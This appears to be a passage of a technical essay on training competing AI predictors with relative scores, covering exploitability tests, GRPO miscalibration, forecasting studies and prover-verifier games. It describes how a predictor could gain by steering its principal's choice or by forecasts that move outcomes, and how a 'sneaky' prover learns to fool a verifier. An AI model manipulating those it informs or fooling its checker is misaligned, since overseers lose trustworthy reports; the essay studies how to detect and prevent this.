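Another approach keeps self-play but penalises the player for moving far from a reference strategy. In the circling game V = xy, this penalty works as follows. Add α/2 times each player's squared distance from a reference point (a, b) to that player's loss. Gradient training now converges, because the eigenvalues of the dynamics are −α ± i instead of ±i. It converges to a point that lies between the reference and the true equilibrium, at a distance from equilibrium of

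α/√(1 + α²) times the distance of the reference

With α = 1, that is about 71% of the distance. If the developer makes the new point the reference and repeats the process, ten rounds reduce the distance to about 3% of its original value. The penalty stops the circling, and moving the reference removes the bias that the penalty would otherwise leave.

DeepNash, the system in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), follows this scheme. It changes the rewards to penalise departures from a reference strategy, trains until play settles, and makes the result the new reference. It reached human expert level at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces.

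Simpler methods may work just as well. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games are large, with millions of distinct situations for a player, but small enough to compute exploitability exactly. For strategies π₁ and π₂ it is

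[max V(π₁′, π₂) − min V(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

where the maximum and minimum run over every alternative strategy for player 1 and player 2 respectively. This is the average of what a perfect opponent would win against each side, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Across 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, three general-purpose policy-gradient methods matched or beat algorithms designed to find equilibria, including the one behind DeepNash. All three limit the size of each update and reward the player for keeping its choices random. The researchers gave this randomness more weight than is usual for single-player problems, and suggest that earlier comparisons may have missed good settings by giving it too little. They caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised method, and that all runs stopped at 10 million steps.

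Later systems support the case for simple methods in much larger games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a Stratego program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. They began with large updates and a strong penalty, then reduced both together, which damped the early cycles without distorting the final strategy. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt, so the match partly tested exploitability as well as strength. KataGo's history suggests, however, that a program trained to find weaknesses might do better than a person.

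*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned Generals.io, a real-time war game with hidden territory. The program trained only against its current self, never past versions, and was rewarded for keeping its choices random. It came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

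A running average of the network's weights was better to deploy than the final network. The average was stronger from the 4,000th training step onwards, by a mean of 65 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and retains defences against opponents that the current version no longer meets. Competing predictors could use the same technique, which takes little computation, but it can't correct a forecast that was wrong throughout training.

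In all these games, the player chooses its own moves, so rewarding randomness makes it explore. A predictor's reports influence the principal, who chooses the action. Random reports help exploration only if they sometimes change the principal's choice, so they cannot fully replace exploration by the principal.

### Testing a trained pair

In a simulation such as Hudson's, the developer knows the true probabilities and could compute exploitability directly. Suppose outcomes are good or bad and the principal takes the action with the highest report. Let M be the trained predictor's highest report. On the action that has this report, a rival can simply tell the truth and gain the predictor's squared error. To get the principal to take any other action a, the rival must report more than M, so it can gain up to

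(p(a) − q(a))² − max(0, M − q(a))²

Here p(a) is the trained predictor's report on action a, and q(a) is the true chance of success. The second term is the rival's squared error if it has to exaggerate. Against B on action 1, the rival can gain up to 0.2² − 0.08² = 0.0336. A predictor's exploitability is the largest gain a rival can make on any action. It is 0.01 for A, 0.0336 for B, 0.09 for C and zero for an honest predictor. C, which beats A, is the easiest to exploit, because a rival needs to exaggerate only slightly to move the principal to the action that C forecasts badly. For a pair of predictors, Rudolph and colleagues average the two exploitability values.

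This test finds mistakes that a match between the trained predictors would miss. In the earlier trap, both predictors underrate the better action and tie with each other, but a rival that tells the truth about that action gains 0.25.

If the developer doesn't know the true probabilities, they can freeze one predictor and train a new rival against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. *GARIP* (2026) uses this method for a game too large for exact calculation. Across ten runs, the new rival's winnings varied by more than the average difference between plain and fictitious self-play, so a single run may not be informative. The winnings are also only a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, one adversary found a new weakness after starting from a different stage of an earlier adversary's training, so several starting points are worth trying. For predictors, the rival must also search over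 large changes in its reports. A rival trained by gradient steps against a principal who always takes the best-looking action would miss the gain of 0.25 for the same reason the original predictors did.

A rival may also win because it is a better forecaster. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty and took their adversary's losses to amateurs as evidence that it was exploiting KataGo rather than outplaying it. With predictors, the developer could train two fresh rivals of equal size, one with a stop-gradient on the principal's choice and one free to steer that choice. If both learn perfectly against B, the first wins 0.0064 and the second almost 0.0336. The difference, about 0.027, is what the second rival gains by steering.

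Low exploitability doesn't guarantee honesty about every action. In the first section's example, with true chances of 0.5 and 0.25, a predictor that reports a chance of zero for the second action still has an exploitability of zero. To find that error, the developer has to use a principal who chooses at random. The reports then don't affect which action is chosen, and the most a rival can gain is the predictor's average squared error over all actions.

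## Evidence from language models trained with relative scores

Developers train language models with the same formula as the zero-sum score, although they use it to reduce noise rather than to keep forecasts honest. In reinforcement learning, a model samples an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to give answers that earned high rewards. A single reward is hard to interpret because almost any answer to an easy question earns a high one. So developers have the model answer each question several times and compare the rewards.

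### Several answers to one question

Suppose the model gives K answers to a question and answer k earns the reward Rₖ. In the leave-one-out method, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models, the training signal for answer k is

Aₖ = Rₖ − [1/(K − 1)] Σ Rᵢ, with the sum running over all i ≠ k

If we replace answers with predictors and rewards with accuracy scores, this becomes Hudson's zero-sum score. The signals for the K answers also add up to zero.

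A popular alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the mean of all K rewards from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Including the answer's own reward in the mean only multiplies every signal by (K − 1)/K. Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects, which matter for forecasting.

### Separate worlds and a shared outcome

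The model gives answer y with probability π(y). Each answer yₖ contributes Aₖ∇log π(yₖ) to the update, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, ∇log π(y) averages to zero over answers sampled from the model. The average is still zero if ∇log π(y) is multiplied by any number that is independent of the answer.

If every answer has its own outcome, the mean reward of the other answers does not depend on the answer being scored. Subtracting that mean from the answer's reward makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason the leave-one-out method excludes an answer's own reward from the mean.

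Subtracting the other answers' scores also leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged if all the answers share one outcome that none of them can influence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) proves this for forecasts, assuming that the model draws its reports independently of the outcome. That assumption fails if publishing a forecast changes the outcome. The other answers' scores then depend on the published answer, so subtracting them changes the expected gradient.

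The bank-run example shows the difference. The comparison is a direct calculation, not a published result. Suppose the model samples two forecasts, 90% and 100%. Publishing 90% leads to a true probability of 90%, and publishing 100% leads to 94.6%. The table gives expected Brier scores, where higher is better.

| Arrangement | Score of 90% | Score of 100% | Relative score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
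| Each forecast is public in its own world | −0.0900 | −0.0540 | +0.0360 |
| One world, where 90% is public | −0.0900 | −0.1000 | −0.0100 |
| One world, where 100% is public | −0.0532 | −0.0540 | −0.0008 |

When each forecast is scored in its own world, the forecast of 100% scores higher because it makes that world more predictable, and training moves the model towards it. When both are scored in the same world, they benefit equally from the greater predictability, so the more accurate one scores higher. A developer who simulates a separate world for each sampled forecast would therefore preserve the model's incentive to manipulate, even though the formula looks like Hudson's.

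A forecast can still gain from influencing a shared outcome. A forecast of 85% would beat 90% by about 0.001 if the newspaper published the 85% forecast, because the true probability would then be 86.4%. It would lose by 0.0025 if the newspaper published 90% instead. If the newspaper picks one of the two at random, 85% loses on average. Sampling can also find large changes that raise the score but that small gradient steps miss, such as the jump from 10% to 70% in the same example, but only if the model sometimes produces such an answer.

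### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides relative scores by their standard deviation, which can make forecasts dishonest even when they have no influence on the outcome. With two answers, the resulting training signals always have opposite signs and the same size, however far apart the scores were. The model therefore learns which forecast was closer to the outcome but not by how much.

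Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". A minimal model chose among 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, and was rewarded with the log score. Under GRPO, it learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error was 0.002, the same as with the leave-one-out method. Both versions' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% equally often, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration.

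The cause is that rewards vary by different amounts under different outcomes. When a model leans towards "yes", its scores are more spread out if the answer turns out to be "no", so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Ye and colleagues derive the target that training then pursues when the number of answers is large. For a yes-or-no event with a true chance of q, it is approximately

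[q/σ₁] / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀]

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the model's scores if the event does and does not happen. If the true chance is 0.7 and the reports cluster tightly around it, this target is about 0.84 under either the Brier or the log score. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target has moved to about 0.93, and so on towards certainty. A developer who trained competing predictors with standard GRPO would lose the honest equilibrium for this reason alone.

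### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained language models with relative scores. They had two 14-billion-parameter models each make pairs of forecasts for 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They then ranked the forecasts in each pair by their distance from the known outcome and trained the model to prefer the closer one. Control models trained on random rankings were less accurate, so the improvement came from the outcomes and not merely from exposure to more news.

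Ranking forecasts discards the size of their errors, and so does GRPO with two answers. This can reward forecasts that are too extreme, and the results are consistent with that. After training, one model's Brier loss was below 0.05 on 33% of questions, up from 23%, but above 0.5 on 8.5%, up from 7.5%.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score as the reward. The model met each question once, in chronological order. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% were. However, some answers then mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. The researchers reduced both faults by penalizing such text and enlarging the training set from 10,000 to 110,000 questions.

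Two successors by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also subtracted the group mean without dividing. *Future-as-Label* trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The model outperformed one seven times its size without this training on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained a larger model with five scoring rules. The table gives results for selected models from the four studies. In the table, lower Brier scores are better.

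| Model | Training signal | Test questions | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | Ranked pairs | 2,300 | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Ranked pairs | 2,300 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Brier score minus group mean | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-32B | Log score minus group mean | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Brier score minus group mean | 965 | 0.186 | 0.165 |

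In the comparison of scoring rules, models trained with different rules did not reach the same forecasts within a realistic amount of training, even though honest reporting is the unique optimum of all five rules. The researchers used the same model, data and number of steps for each rule. After 200 steps, the calibration error ranged from 0.043 for the log score to 0.095 for a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%, compared with 0.110 for the untrained model. Most of the comparison uses one training run per rule, so part of the spread may be chance.

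Ye and colleagues extended the method to a model that searches for its own evidence and forecasts each event on several dates. Its Brier loss, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on held-out events. Assigning equal probability to every outcome would have given a loss of 0.771. When they restored GRPO's division, the probabilities became less accurate, but the model's top choice was right about as often.

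The forecasts in these studies could not change the outcomes during training, because the events had already happened. Turtel and colleagues say in *Future-as-Label* that the outcomes are independent of the model and that they did not evaluate feedback after deployment. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a setting where forecasts could matter in *FutureWorld*, because their system trains on events that are still undecided. Each evening, an agent forecasts the next day's events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The system stores the forecasts, collects the outcomes a day later and updates the model. But the training loop doesn't pass the forecasts to anyone who might act on them, and a forecast could not affect the temperature anyway.

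In all this work, therefore, subtracting the other answers' scores only reduced noise. The gains are good evidence that policy gradients can teach a large model to forecast more accurately from single outcomes. There was nothing to manipulate, so the work did not test whether relative scores prevent manipulation.

### Language models trained against each other

Other experiments put language models into real competition, though not over forecasts of outside events. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Because one side may have an advantage, such as moving first, they subtracted from each reward a running average of past rewards for the same role in the same game.

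Without this subtraction, training collapsed: the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Subtracting the running average changes only the noise and the overall size of the update, not its expected direction. A game with the same incentives can therefore train well or fail depending on how noisy the gradients are. Calculations with exact gradients would not reveal this difference.

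At three points in the training run, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. These win rates rule out sudden failure, but not circling through strategies without lasting improvement. However, the model also did better against outside opponents and on reasoning tests, which suggests real progress.

In a *prover-verifier game*, a large model (the prover) writes solutions to mathematics problems and a smaller one (the verifier) estimates whether they are correct. The prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that do. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, note that there is no formal guarantee of finding the game's equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

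Kirchner and colleagues train the two models in turn. In each round, they reset both to their starting weights, train the verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, and then train the prover against the fixed verifier. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to fool the verifier, which is consistent with the game approaching equilibrium. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal power, the verifier stopped becoming more robust. The researchers suspect this last result occurred because a prover of similar ability can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes, but they don't rule out poor training settings.

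The form of the reward also mattered. When the prover's reward put its assigned role ahead of convincing the verifier, the number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and rose again only from the fifth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover developed a different style for each role, so the verifier could tell the roles apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

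Competition also reduced accuracy, because one model had to both solve the problems and make its solutions easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the second task to a separate "translator", which rewrites a fixed solver's solution. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy with the translator was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. Kim and Lee describe training as stable, but they show only two rounds, which is too few to reveal a slow cycle.

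These results support resetting players and training them against a mixture of past opponents, as AlphaStar's league did. They are weaker evidence about two predictors that update together. The verifier forecasts whether a solution is correct, but the prover can change the solution to exploit the verifier's mistakes. A rival predictor can only influence which action or outcome both predictors face.

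### Language models whose forecasts move the outcome

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model on outcomes that its own forecasts changed. The closest work places existing models in simulated markets without updating their weights.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 rounds. With m for their average forecast, the price in the two types of market was

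(20/21)(m + 3) or (20/21)(123 − m)

plus a little random noise. Both markets have a fixed point at 60, with slopes of about 0.95 and −0.95. The models converged slowly in the first market and quickly, with oscillations, in the second. The linear calculations for published forecasts lead one to expect this difference. If all the forecasters move halfway from their last forecast to the latest price, they remove about 2% of their error per round in the first market and 98% in the second.

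*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a similar market, where forecasts of the next price help set the current one. With some frontier models, the price settled at the correct value of 60, while other models produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three rounds. In mixed groups with the same set-up, the price settled in some runs and bubbled repeatedly in others. Advanced models began to follow trends when the others did, which could earn them more at the expense of weaker forecasters but also make prices more volatile. Each model's earnings depended only on its own accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would behave under a zero-sum score.

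Researchers could train models in such a market and compare ordinary with relative scores, but they would have to change the noise first. In the market of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the noise has the same variance at every price. No price is easier to forecast than another, so even a lone predictor with an ordinary score would not improve its score by moving the price away from 60. If the noise shrank as the price rose, a lone predictor would have an incentive to push the price up, and the experiment could test whether a relative score removes that incentive.
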